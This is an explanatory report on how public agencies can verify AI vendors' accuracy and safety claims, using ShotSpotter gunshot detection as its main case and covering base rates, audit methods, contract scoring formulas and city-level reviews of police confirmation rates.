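# How governments can verify AI vendors' accuracy and safety claims

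## What is a vendor's accuracy or safety claim, and how can it be checked?

Public agencies buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems to detect gunshots, match faces and forecast crime, and they often judge those systems by figures the vendor supplies. A vendor claim is a statement about how accurate, effective, unbiased or safe the vendor's system is. Verifying a claim means checking it against evidence the vendor does not control. Recalculating a figure from the vendor's own records checks little more than the arithmetic.

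SoundThinking, a US company, sells ShotSpotter, a network of outdoor microphones that alerts police to suspected gunfire, and advertises it as 97 percent accurate. Yet in June 2023 New York police could confirm only 13 percent of ShotSpotter's alerts as shootings, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. Both figures can be correct, because they measure different things. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) explains that SoundThinking counts an alert as correct unless a police client reports an error. An alert that sends an officer to an empty street therefore still counts as correct if the police don't report it to the company. The New York auditors counted an alert as a confirmed shooting only where police had evidence such as a casing, a victim or a witness.

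### Four kinds of claim

Technical accuracy is about whether the output itself is correct, for example whether the sound was a gunshot. To check this, someone has to run the system on cases with known answers, such as rounds that police fire at recorded times and places, mixed with fireworks and backfiring cars. A law review article, *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), lists the steps a developer should take before quoting a figure (validation testing, algorithm verification and an analysis of error rates) and argues that SoundThinking largely ignored them.

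Whether an alert has operational value, meaning that it helped the officer who received it, is a separate question. Answering it requires comparing the alert with what the officer would have had otherwise, usually a 911 call. Phoenix, Arizona, uses a rival system called FireFLY. Police commander Gabriel Lopez told Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, that an internal evaluation put response times in the targeted areas at 12 minutes, down from 18. Six minutes matter a great deal to someone with a gunshot wound, but the department added most of its sensors as it opened two real-time crime centers, so part of the improvement may come from the centers.

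A vendor makes a claim about effect when it says that its system changed something in the world, typically by reducing crime. SoundThinking cites a 46 percent reduction in violent crime in Cincinnati after police began using ShotSpotter. A before-and-after figure like this cannot separate the effect of the sensors from that of everything else that changed in the city. Crime also fell in Phoenix, but Lopez conceded that there were too many variables to credit FireFLY. Researchers address this problem by comparing places that have sensors with places that don't but had similar crime records beforehand, to see whether their crime records later diverge. A study of this design in Kansas City, Missouri, found that police collected more ballistic evidence where the sensors were, but that shootings with confirmed victims did not change, according to a summary by the National Institute of Justice,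 the research agency of the US Justice Department.

A safety claim is a claim that the system will avoid serious harm. This is the hardest kind of claim to check, because serious harm is usually rare and a short trial may not contain any. On its website, SoundThinking responds to the charge that its alerts lead police to treat everyone nearby as an armed threat with the sentence "There is no evidence to support this claim." How reassuring that is depends on whether anyone has looked for evidence. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also make safety claims, for example that a model will refuse to help with a weapon. They support these claims partly with red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

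Claims about accuracy are easily confused with claims about operational value and effect. Replying to the New York audit, SoundThinking (2024) complained that the auditors had ignored "whether ShotSpotter provides awareness of gunfire in real time" and how it saves lives. These benefits are reasonable to want from a gunshot detector, but claims about them need their own evidence, because a detector can be accurate without saving anyone and can save a life even if its accuracy figure is wrong.

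### Right and wrong alerts

Most disputes about technical accuracy are about the numbers in a four-cell table that compares a system's outputs with the correct answers. Suppose a detector listens to 100,000 loud bangs, of which 100 are gunshots. It catches 99 percent of the gunshots and wrongly raises an alert for 1 percent of the other bangs.

| | Gunshot | Some other bang | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
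| Alert | 99 (true positives) | 999 (false positives) | 1,098 |
| No alert | 1 (false negative) | 98,901 (true negatives) | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

A false positive is a wrong alert, such as a firework reported as a gunshot. A false negative is a real event that the system fails to report. Recall is the share of real events that the system reports, here 99 out of 100. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 99 out of 1,098, or 9 percent. So an officer who answers this detector's alerts will find that ten out of eleven are false, even though both rates in its specification sound excellent.

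The reason is the base rate, meaning how common the event is among everything the system examines. Gunshots make up one bang in a thousand, so 1 percent of the other bangs is still ten times the number of gunshots. With b for the base rate:

precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

If gunshots made up 10 percent of the bangs, the same detector would be right in 92 percent of its alerts, and if they made up half, in 99 percent. A seller can therefore easily produce a flattering figure without being dishonest, by testing on a collection in which half the sounds are gunshots. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes the same problem with software that detects AI-written essays. A detector with 95 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate has a precision of 95 percent when AI wrote half the essays, and about 16 percent when it wrote one in a hundred.

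Accuracy in its everyday sense, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is misleading for rare events. The invented detector scores 99 percent, but a dead microphone that never raises an alert would score 99.9 percent, because it would be wrong only about the 100 gunshots.

The term "false positive rate" is also ambiguous. Statisticians use it to mean the share of non-events that trigger an alert, which is 1 percent in the table. Some sellers use it to mean the share of alerts that are wrong, which is 91 percent in the table. SoundThinking advertises a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, which must be a share of alerts because the data behind it consist of published alerts and client complaints. A buyer should always ask which two numbers the seller divided to get the rate.

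*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate, to work out how good a detector has to be. The invented detector has a ratio of 99, just enough for half its alerts to be right when the base rate is 1 percent. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, it would need a ratio of 999. The paper examines the software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. Where 3 percent of defendants are later arrested for a violent felony, a "high risk" label needs a ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, but published evidence puts current tools at roughly 2 to 6. Rescaling the scores to match observed frequencies does not help, because it leaves the defendants in the same order.

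Most detectors give each case a score and raise an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold cuts false positives but adds false negatives. Suppose a stricter setting on the invented detector caught 80 of the 100 gunshots and raised only 100 false alarms. Precision would rise from 9 to 44 percent, but 20 shootings would go unreported instead of one. The right setting depends on how bad a wasted trip is compared with a missed victim, and that is for the agency to decide. The agency should not accept recall measured at one threshold and false alarms measured at another.

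All of these measures depend on ground truth, the best available record of what actually happened. For gunfire that record is poor. A shot into the air may leave nothing for an officer to find, and New York police could neither confirm nor rule out 82 percent of the June 2023 alerts. Precision was therefore somewhere between 13 percent, if none of those alerts was real gunfire, and 95 percent, if all of them were. Scene reports alone cannot narrow that range. Missed shots are even harder to count. SoundThinking says that residents never report 80 to 85 percent of gunfire to 911, and a shot that no microphone detects and no caller reports goes unrecorded. Recall calculated from police reports therefore tends to be too high, which is a good reason to fire test rounds.

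### How many cases are enough?

A checker can rarely examine everything, and two rules of thumb cover much of what a sample can support. One is for estimating a proportion, such as precision. MacEwan University's *10.4 Margin of Error and Sample Size Calculation for Proportion* gives the cautious version, which assumes the worst case of a true proportion of one half:

n = 0.25 × (1.96 / E)²

E is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95 percent confidence. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 384.16, so the checker needs 385 cases. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

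For a police department, 385 alerts is a modest number, less than half of what New York received from ShotSpotter in one month. For the rule to hold, someone other than the seller has to draw the cases at random, and a city that wants a figure for each district needs about 385 cases from each. Estimating recall takes much more checking than estimating precision, because the 385 cases must be real events. If one bang in a thousand is a gunshot, a checker would have to review about 385,000 bangs to find 385 gunshots.

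The other rule applies when a test finds no failures. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so zero failures in n trials shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Medical researchers have long used this "rule of three". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence on the harms of treatments, pairs it with questions that suit any safety claim: how thorough were the methods for detecting harm, how many patients did the researchers follow, and for how long?

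*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI models. A model that gives no harmful answer to 520 test prompts may still give one up to 0.57 percent of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent takes 299 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes about 3,000, more than any of the eight public test suites Kaur reviewed contains. A test of ordinary size with no failures is strong evidence against harms that occur once in 100 requests, but almost no evidence against a catastrophe that might occur once in 100,000. Kaur does not conclude, as some critics do, that such tests are worthless.

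The arithmetic also makes a vendor's system look better than it is unless the trials are independent and the test resembles real use. Test prompts often aren't independent, because their writers produce them in families from a few templates. Kaur calculates that with 25 similar prompts to a family and a mild correlation between the answers, a test provides only as much information as an independent test about 29 percent of its size, so 520 prompts would count as around 150. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not measure how closely the tests resemble a determined attack, which matters most for catastrophic harm.

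### Who does the checking?

The buying agency is the natural first checker because it holds the records of what officers found when they answered an alert, but it also has an interest in defending its decision to buy. Inspectors general are independent offices within a government that investigate its agencies' performance and spending. Comptrollers audit public money, and some have a role in approving contracts. New York's comptroller later refused to register an extension of the ShotSpotter agreement, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*. National measurement laboratories, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can run competing products on the same test data. This is useful for measuring technical accuracy but provides little information about crime on a city's streets. Regulators can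 require vendors to prove their claims before selling a product if the law allows it, as it does for medicines.

Universities have the statisticians needed to study a system's effects, and they can also test a vendor's claims one by one. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (Blake, 2026), a University of Michigan brief, examined three claims from SoundThinking's website, about responding to more gunfire, arriving faster and finding evidence. It concluded that the system met none of them in Detroit. Journalists cannot compel an answer, but they can report that they asked. In Phoenix, Buchanan requested the police department's more recent evaluations of FireFLY and had not received them when the story ran on December 3, 2026, the day after the city council voted 8–1 to spend up to $6.1 million on another five years of the system.

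## Where does the 97 percent figure for gunshot detection come from?

SoundThinking's 97 percent figure comes from a log of customer complaints, not from a test of how well the system identifies guns and firecrackers set off near its microphones. The company counts the alerts it sent and the errors that police departments reported, decides which of those reports to accept, and treats everything else as correct. A consulting firm it hired has checked the calculations. Which mistakes the figure reflects depends on where they enter the system and who can notice them.

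### From a bang to an alert

A typical ShotSpotter installation has 15 to 20 microphones per square mile, according to *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method*. Brendan Max, who wrote the paper, runs the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Cook County, Illinois, and so has a professional interest in challenging ShotSpotter evidence. ShotSpotter's own engineers describe the sensors in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021). Each sensor contains a small computer that detects sudden rises in sound, measures the power, shape and frequencies of the first quarter of a second, and sends the results to a central server.

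The server works out the location from arrival times. Sound travels about 340 meters a second, so if microphone A picks up a bang one second before microphone B, the source was about 340 meters closer to A:

distance to B − distance to A = speed of sound × (arrival time at B − arrival time at A)

The points on a map that satisfy this equation form a hyperbola. Another microphone adds another curve, and the gun was where the curves cross. Finding that point takes at least three microphones. Three sometimes leave two possible points, and a fourth is then needed to tell which is right. Echoes are the main problem in a city, because a sound that bounces off a building arrives late and makes the source seem farther away. To exclude them, the software looks for the largest set of arrival times that fit sound traveling straight from a single source. Each microphone receives different echoes, so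 their arrival times rarely fit the same source.

Next the system decides whether the bang was a gunshot. It retrieves two seconds of audio from each of the two nearest sensors and turns each clip into an image made of 19 tiles. Some tiles show the waveform and the spectrum. Others show the time of day and recent incidents nearby, so the classification can depend partly on when and where the sound occurred. A neural network designed for sorting pictures then classifies the images. The engineers trained it on field recordings that human reviewers had labeled. They acknowledge that ground truth such as shell casings or video is missing "in the vast majority of cases" and that they expect some of the labels to be wrong. If reviewers regularly mistook a certain firework for a pistol, the network would learn to make the same mistake.

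Since 2011, company employees have made the final decision on each candidate after listening to it and looking at its waveform, and they can overrule the machine in either direction. According to a confidential manual obtained by the Associated Press, they should consider whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire and whether the pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". They are supposed to finish within 60 seconds of the bang. In New York in June 2023, alerts reached police after 43 seconds on average, according to the New York City Comptroller.

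The share of alerts that are real gunfire depends heavily on these reviewers' quick judgments. In 2021 the company told the Associated Press that reviewers agreed with the machine's classifications more than 90 percent of the time. Max cites a letter to a Chicago city committee with figures for eleven months of the same year, in which reviewers rejected 648,332 of the machine's gunfire classifications and upheld 43,060, a rejection rate of 94 percent. Both could be true if the company's figure includes the many noises that the machine and the reviewers both classified as harmless. The engineers also say that they combine the results from the two images to miss as few shots as possible, which would send a lot of harmless noise to the reviewers. The company says that reviewers complete a two-month certification and must detect gunfire with 99 percent accuracy. Max, relying on court records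 and similar material, describes two to six weeks of on-the-job mentoring.

One such judgment came up in the prosecution of Michael Williams, a Chicago man charged with murder. The algorithm had labeled the sound a firecracker with 98 percent confidence, and a reviewer changed the label to a gunshot. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. The reviewer may still have been right about the sound, but the 97 percent figure is calculated from customer complaints, which would not settle that question.

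### The test with real guns

The company does have live-fire data. In December 2018, Pittsburgh police fired three handguns into a bullet trap at nine places, in single shots and bursts of three, for a total of 324 rounds in 162 trials. ShotSpotter detected all 162 and located 96.9 percent of them to within 25 meters, a figure that resembles the advertised 97 percent only by coincidence.

This is much better evidence than a complaint log, because the testers knew when and where every shot was fired. By the rule of three, no misses in 162 trials puts the miss rate below about 1.9 percent in similar conditions. The true bound is higher, since the trials came from only nine places and were hardly independent. Conditions were also favorable. Calhoun and colleagues say that Pittsburgh's sensors are unusually dense, that there was almost no wind, and that five of the nine places were parking lots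 or playing fields. At one playing field the system registered only 33 of 36 individual shots, but this did not lower the score because a burst counted as one incident.

The test could not have produced a false positive rate, because the police fired only guns. A detector that classified every bang as a gunshot would also have scored 100 percent. Tests can include other noises, and Max points to a trial of a rival system called SECURES in Hampton and Newport News, Virginia. Testers independent of the manufacturer set off firecrackers as well as guns and measured both false positives and missed gunshots.

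### Correct unless someone complains

SoundThinking was already using the 97 percent figure in its marketing when it commissioned a check of the figure in 2021. The best-known edition of that check, Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), covers 672,496 alerts from 2019 through 2021 and reports an accuracy of 97.69 percent and a false positive rate of 0.36 percent. A later edition by Edgeworth Economics, the firm's sister company, added 270,367 alerts from 2022. Using the same method, it found an accuracy of 97.63 percent for that year and the same false positive rate.

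The auditors asked SoundThinking for the number of alerts it had published, the potential errors clients had reported, the company's conclusions about those errors, and samples of the monthly scorecards it sends to clients. They checked that the scorecards matched the other data and recalculated the rates. All of the data came from SoundThinking, and the auditors did not visit any scenes or, as far as their account of the method shows, listen to any recordings.

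An error enters these data only after a police department reports it and SoundThinking opens a ticket and reviews the incident. The review can conclude that the alert was a false positive, that reviewers or software wrongly dismissed real gunfire, that the sensors missed it, or that the location was off by more than 25 meters. It can also conclude that the client was mistaken or that the system was never meant to detect the incident, for example because the shot was indoors. Alerts that nobody questions count as correct, and the headline figure includes about 12,000 alerts to clients from whom the company did not expect feedback, such as those on pilot programs.

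The recorded false positive rate is therefore a product of three numbers:

recorded rate = share of alerts that are false × share of those that clients report × share of reports that the company accepts

Edgeworth knew the result of this multiplication but not the first two numbers. Suppose that the company accepts every report. All the situations in this table then produce the published rate of 0.36 percent:

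| Alerts that are really false | False alerts that clients report | Recorded false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | 100% | 0.36% |
| 2% | 18% | 0.36% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 0.36% |
| 50% | 0.72% | 0.36% |

In the third row, about 134,500 of the 672,496 alerts would have been false, and police departments across the country would have reported about 2,400 of them. The audit provides no evidence for choosing between that row and the first.

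Reporting appears to be patchy. Max writes that when lawyers in a Chicago case subpoenaed every notice from 2020 in which the city had asked SoundThinking to reclassify an incident, the company produced 27. Chicago is a large customer. The 43,060 classifications that reviewers upheld there in eleven months of 2021 amount to about 15 percent of the company's alerts nationwide that year. In New York, police deemed 47 alerts in June 2023 unfounded, 5 percent of that month's total and about fourteen times the rate in the audits.

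The mix of errors also suggests underreporting. False positives make up only 0.36 of the 2.31 percentage points of recorded error, and the rest comes from shots that the system missed, dismissed or put in the wrong place. A missed shooting usually comes to light because there is a victim or a 911 caller, so somebody has a reason to complain. After a false alert, an officer finds nothing and leaves, so departments probably report false alerts less often than missed shootings.

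### Why the robustness test doesn't help

Edgeworth recognized that its result depended on clients reporting errors, so it tried to check whether differences in reporting affected the result. It ranked clients by how often they reported potential errors and identified those at or below the 5th and 10th percentiles. It first recalculated accuracy without these clients. It then included them but assumed that they had reported as often as the client at the 5th or 10th percentile, and that every extra report was a genuine error. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time, and the auditors concluded that accuracy did not appear to be sensitive to differences in reporting.

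That is a reasonable test when a few clients report no errors and most report diligently. It can't detect underreporting by all clients, because its benchmark is itself a client, and one that reports less than most. Suppose that 20 percent of alerts are false everywhere, that clients accounting for a tenth of all alerts report nothing, and that the client at the 10th percentile reports 0.5 percent of its false alerts. Raising the silent clients to that level adds only 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.005, or 0.01 percentage points, to the recorded error rate, although the real error rate is 20 percent.

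Removing the clients that report few errors is no more informative, because measured accuracy almost has to fall without them. For 2019 it fell from 97.39 to 96.65 percent, slightly under the advertised figure. The auditors could have learned more by measuring accuracy among the clients that report the most errors. Better still, they could have drawn 385 alerts at random, enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and had someone independent try to establish what happened in each case.

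Edgeworth was fairly careful with its wording. Its 2022 report says the system was accurate "based on client reports", and when Edgeworth announced the first edition, it called SoundThinking's claims consistent with customer feedback. SoundThinking tends to drop this qualification in its own material. Its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a rebuttal of an activist group that wants cities to drop ShotSpotter, asserts that "virtually every ShotSpotter alert actually is a gunshot" and cites the 97 percent figure as proof.

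### The company's defense

Campaign Zero had argued that the audit was unreliable because it depended on client reports, and that Chicago had reported no false positives for six months of 2021. SoundThinking replied that agencies' standard practice is to report errors rather than confirm alerts. It added that agencies have a financial reason to report errors, because its contracts guarantee 90 percent accuracy and reduce the fee if the system falls short. It did not offer its own figure for Chicago.

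Departments have only a weak financial incentive to report errors. A department with 1,000 alerts a year and a recorded error rate of 3 percent would have to document roughly 70 more errors before it saved any money, and each report takes an officer's time. A department might still file reports to help improve the system, which the company says it encourages, but willingness to do so is likely to vary a lot between departments.

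SoundThinking makes a better argument about what should replace the complaint log in its letter to the New York comptroller, where it objects to counting only alerts for which police found evidence. Revolvers don't eject casings, casings from a gun fired in a car may stay in the car, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company attached five recordings of alerts that police had never confirmed and said that anyone could hear they were gunfire. It is right that a lack of evidence doesn't make an alert false. But the same reasoning applies to the 97 percent figure, which treats an alert as correct if the customer doesn't complain, even though a missing complaint doesn't prove that the alert was correct.

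It also argues that an alert is digital evidence of gunfire because it comes with a recording. This is a circular argument for the accuracy of alerts. But a checker could play a random selection of the recordings to independent experts without telling them how ShotSpotter had classified each sound. The experts would not always be sure. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics specialist at Montana State University, told the Associated Press that some recordings are obviously gunshots, while others are "just a ping, ping, ping" and a listener can talk himself into hearing a gunshot.

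### New York's contract formula

New York police wrote a performance standard into their contract when they renewed it in 2021, and it took effect the following March. ShotSpotter must detect 90 percent of outdoor, unsilenced gunfire in the areas it covers and locate it within 25 meters. The contract measures this with a formula:

score = published / (published + missed + false negatives)

Published incidents are the alerts the company sent. Missed incidents are confirmed outdoor shootings the sensors did not detect, and false negatives are shootings the system detected but software or a reviewer dismissed. If the score for a borough is below 90 percent in at least two months of a quarter, the company owes the city two weeks' fees for that borough.

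ShotSpotter did worst in Manhattan, where it fell short of 90 percent in 8 months of 2022. The company blamed noise, dense building and the nature of construction in Harlem, and it moved and replaced sensors there. The first five columns below come from the comptroller's audit. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows how many more alerts would have brought the month up to 90 percent.

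| 2022 | Published | Missed | False negatives | Score | Extra alerts needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 102 | 18 | 2 | 84% | 78 |
| February | 105 | 25 | 5 | 78% | 165 |
| March | 107 | 11 | 4 | 88% | 28 |
| April | 149 | 15 | 6 | 88% | 40 |
| May | 145 | 10 | 2 | 92% | 0 |
| June | 133 | 16 | 5 | 86% | 56 |
| July | 95 | 7 | 11 | 84% | 67 |
| August | 153 | 12 | 5 | 90% | 0 |
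| September | 146 | 14 | 5 | 88% | 25 |
| October | 125 | 11 | 2 | 91% | 0 |
| November | 115 | 7 | 2 | 93% | 0 |
| December | 143 | 10 | 8 | 89% | 19 |

In February the company published 105 alerts and failed to report 30 shootings, so it scored 105/135, or 78 percent. If it had also sent police to 165 slammed doors and backfiring cars, it would have scored (105 + 165) / (135 + 165), or 270/300, which is 90 percent. The formula has no term for false positives, so a false alert counts as a success. At a score of 90 percent, nine alerts of any kind make up for one missed shooting. Nothing suggests that SoundThinking padded its alerts, but the contract can penalize the company for missing a shooting and never for a false alarm, and its reviewers have only seconds to decide about a sound they are unsure of.

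The formula equals recall only if every published alert is for real gunfire and police know about every shot the system missed. If only 50 of February's 105 alerts had been gunfire, recall would have been 50 out of 80, or 63 percent. The contract also counts a missed shooting against the company only once police have confirmed it, but counts an alert in the company's favor whether or not police confirm it.

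In its letter to the comptroller, SoundThinking lists these monthly scores for every borough under the heading of accuracy. It calls them consistent with Edgeworth's 97 percent, although Edgeworth's figure subtracts reported false positives and the New York score does not count them. The company also describes New York's requirement as stricter than any other customer's, which is true in one respect, because it has to reach the target in each borough separately. The penalties from January 2022 to June 2024 came to $90,756, about half of one percent of the fees.

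The company's usual contract does include false positives. SoundThinking describes the error rate as false positives plus false negatives, divided by alerts plus false negatives. For February in Manhattan, with the 165 hypothetical false alarms and all 30 unreported shootings counted as false negatives, that formula would give an accuracy of 35 percent instead of 90 if police reported every false alarm. If they reported none, it would give 90 percent, because the two formulas are identical when there are no reported false positives.

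## What did independent reviews of gunshot detection find?

City auditors and academics who have reviewed ShotSpotter mostly relied on police records of what officers found after an alert. In every city with comparable records, officers found no evidence of a shooting after more than half of alerts, and in some cities after about nine in ten. These records don't show how many alerts were wrong, because real gunfire often leaves no evidence. The reviews provide better evidence about missed shootings with a victim and about how quickly police arrive.

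### What officers found at the scene

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) has the largest count, covering 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, including 4,556 reports of a crime that probably involved a gun. That is 9.1 percent of all alerts, or 10.9 percent of those with an outcome. Officers closed 29,480 alerts with a catch-all code, "other police service".

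These percentages rest on messy records. The office included about 8,400 alerts that dispatchers had tagged as duplicates, and 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome. Because the two numbers are so close, many of these may be the same alerts, in which case 10.9 percent is the better figure. The gun crimes it counted also weren't necessarily confirmed shootings, since they included people caught with an illegal gun, who may not have fired it, and every homicide, whatever the weapon.

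The inspector general's staff also matched 1,056 alerts to police stops of 1,740 people. Officers recovered at least one gun after 152 of those alerts. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match any alert. The staff read a sample of 72 of these and found that many officers were referring to how often alerts occurred in the area, not to a particular alert. The office concluded that ShotSpotter had changed how some officers perceive and treat people in places with frequent alerts. This is some evidence for a milder version of a claim SoundThinking dismisses on its website, that alerts lead police to treat everyone nearby as an armed threat. The effect may not occur everywhere. Police in Durham, North Carolina, forbade officers to detain anyone solely because of an alert and received no complaints about ShotSpotter responses during a year-long pilot.

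The New York City Comptroller's auditors found that police confirmed 20 percent of alerts in July 2022, 17 percent in September 2022 and between 8 and 13 percent in each month from January to June 2023. The auditors picked July because ShotSpotter's contract score was lowest that month, and they warn against projecting their results to other periods. Their definition of a confirmed shooting was fairly generous. A 911 call reporting a shooting could be enough, so an alert triggered by a firework could count as confirmed if a resident mistook the sound for gunfire and called 911.

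Researchers have since produced similar counts for smaller cities. Duke University's law school organized evaluations in two North Carolina cities. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (Cook and Soliman, 2024) covers the Durham pilot, and *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) covers the first 18 months in Fayetteville. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (VerBruggen, 2025), an evidence review published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, includes figures for a third city, Winston-Salem.

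| City and period | Alerts | Police found evidence | Police ruled out gunfire | What counted as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 | 9% | No figure | A report of a probable gun crime |
| New York, June 2023 | 940 | 13% | 5% | Casings, video, a victim, a witness or a 911 call, among others |
| Durham, December 2022 to December 2023 | 1,039 | 16% | No figure | Enough for a report of a crime involving gunfire |
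| Fayetteville, September 2023 to March 2025 | 975 | 33% | No figure | Any physical evidence, victim, witness, arrest or report |
| Winston-Salem, from August 2021 | About 3,700 | 43% | 1% | "Distinct evidence of gunfire" |

Police confirmed a shooting for 320 of Fayetteville's 975 alerts, or 33 percent. They confirmed 67 percent of the alerts that had a matching 911 call and about 24 percent of those that didn't. Gettleman and Kendall apply the lower rate to all alerts when they conclude that at most about 24 percent can be linked to a confirmed shooting.

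All five cities used the same product, so differences in its accuracy are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 9 and 43 percent. The cities define a confirmed alert differently, and their police put different amounts of effort into searching, so a confirmation rate partly measures how well police search. VerBruggen describes research that sorts police departments by how they respond. In some, officers make a cursory check for victims and suspects. In others, they get out of the car, canvass the area and leave cards for possible witnesses. A few departments use dogs trained to find casings.

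### Between 13 and 95 percent

The precision of New York's 940 alerts in June 2023 depends on the 771 that police could neither confirm nor rule out. With q for the share of those that were real gunfire, and 122 confirmed shootings:

precision = (122 + 771 × q) / 940

Each value of q also implies how often police found evidence when a gun really had been fired.

| Unconfirmed alerts that were gunfire (q) | Precision | Real gunfire for which police found evidence |
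|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 100% |
| 25% | 33% | 39% |
| 50% | 54% | 24% |
| 75% | 74% | 17% |
| 100% | 95% | 14% |

Even the top of the range falls short of SoundThinking's 97 percent, because police ruled out 5 percent of the alerts.

SoundThinking gave Chicago the same reply it gave New York, that missing evidence does not make an alert false. *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* adds that officers have limited time to search and that the Chicago data come from a period of pandemic and unrest. These points rebut the claim that nine in ten alerts are false, but they don't show that 97 percent are correct.

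It is possible to say a little more by asking how often real gunfire leaves evidence that police can find:

precision = share of alerts confirmed / share of real gunfire for which police find evidence

If 95 percent of New York's alerts were real gunfire, police found evidence of only about one in seven of those shootings. Police in Winston-Salem found evidence after 43 percent of alerts. Some of those alerts may have been false, so police found evidence for at least 43 percent of the real ones. If New York police also found evidence for at least 43 percent of real alerts, no more than 30 percent of the city's alerts were gunfire. The two cities differ in too many ways to treat this as an estimate, but New York officers spent an average of 32 minutes at the scene of an unconfirmed alert, so haste alone is unlikely to explain why they found so little.

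Durham allows a fairer comparison, because the same officers answered both alerts and 911 calls in the same three square miles, and two cars were supposed to respond to each. Cook and Soliman found that police confirmed 28 percent of the incidents that only residents reported, but 9 percent of those that only ShotSpotter reported. Revolvers, which don't eject casings, and reluctant witnesses ought to hamper both kinds of investigation, so they probably don't explain the gap. The rates are 23 and 9 percent when shootings in which someone was hit, which callers rarely miss, are excluded.

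Some of that difference would exist even if every alert were accurate, because a caller is a potential witness and people are more likely to call about a long burst of fire, which scatters more casings. Each additional shot in a Durham alert raised the chance of a 911 call by about 6 percentage points and the chance of confirmation by about 3, and almost half of the alerts were for a single shot. Fayetteville's records are less clear. Police there opened an incident file for 18 percent of alerts without a 911 call and for 18 percent of calls without an alert, which suggests that the two were about equally reliable. But when Gettleman and Kendall looked for a matching entry in the city's database of crimes against people, they found one for 1.5 percent of the alerts and 5.8 percent of the calls.

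These comparisons cast doubt on a precision near 95 percent, at least in Durham, but they are too rough to provide another estimate. They also don't measure whether alerts are useful, since reports that are often wrong, such as 911 calls, can still be worth responding to.

SoundThinking's second argument from experience is that officers would lose confidence in alerts that kept leading to dead ends and stop relying on them. But most alerts in Chicago did lead to dead ends. An officer on an empty street can't tell whether the noise was a pistol or a firework, so even years of answering alerts would teach them little about the detector's accuracy.

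The label on each alert gives some indication of how sure the company is. In Fayetteville, 117 of the 975 alerts were labeled "probable gunfire" instead of "single gunshot" or "multiple gunshots". Where no resident had called, police recovered casings after 8 percent of the "probable gunfire" alerts, 11 percent of the "single gunshot" alerts and 23 percent of the "multiple gunshots" alerts. This is partly because more shots leave more casings to find, but a city could reasonably ask for separate accuracy figures for each label.

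### Shootings that produced no alert

Missed shootings are easier to count when someone is hit, because police usually learn about the victim. During Durham's pilot, police learned of 52 shootings that wounded or killed someone in the covered area. ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of them, and residents reported 50 of them to 911.

ShotSpotter missed 26 of the 52 shootings, but it isn't designed to detect shots fired indoors or inside vehicles. Cook and Soliman attribute eight of the misses to failures by ShotSpotter. In three, an employee at the company's review center heard the sound and wrongly decided it wasn't gunfire. In four, the sensors produced no signal, and in one, the system put the shooting in the wrong place. Fourteen people were wounded or killed in those eight shootings. If the system wasn't designed to detect any of the other 18, it caught 26 of 34, or 76 percent. With so few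 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 88 percent, which is still below the 90 percent that New York's contract requires.

Cook and Soliman put ShotSpotter's detection rate at 60 percent for all confirmed shootings in the area, with or without a victim. This figure favors ShotSpotter in one respect, because 73 of the 282 shootings were known only from an alert, so ShotSpotter could not have missed them. The 209 shootings with a 911 call provide a cleaner test. ShotSpotter also reported 96 of those, or 46 percent, although an unknown number of the rest were indoors or in cars.

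Other estimates are more favorable. VerBruggen cites an analysis by the newspaper *South Side Weekly* in which ShotSpotter missed about 20 percent of outdoor shootings within its range in Chicago, some of which may have involved silencers or small-caliber guns. In staged tests, gunshot detectors identified 70 percent of shots in St. Louis, 81 percent in Redwood City, California, 90 percent in Las Vegas and more than 99 percent in Charleston, South Carolina. Some of these tests are more than twenty years old, and the results vary so widely that a city has good reason to run its own.

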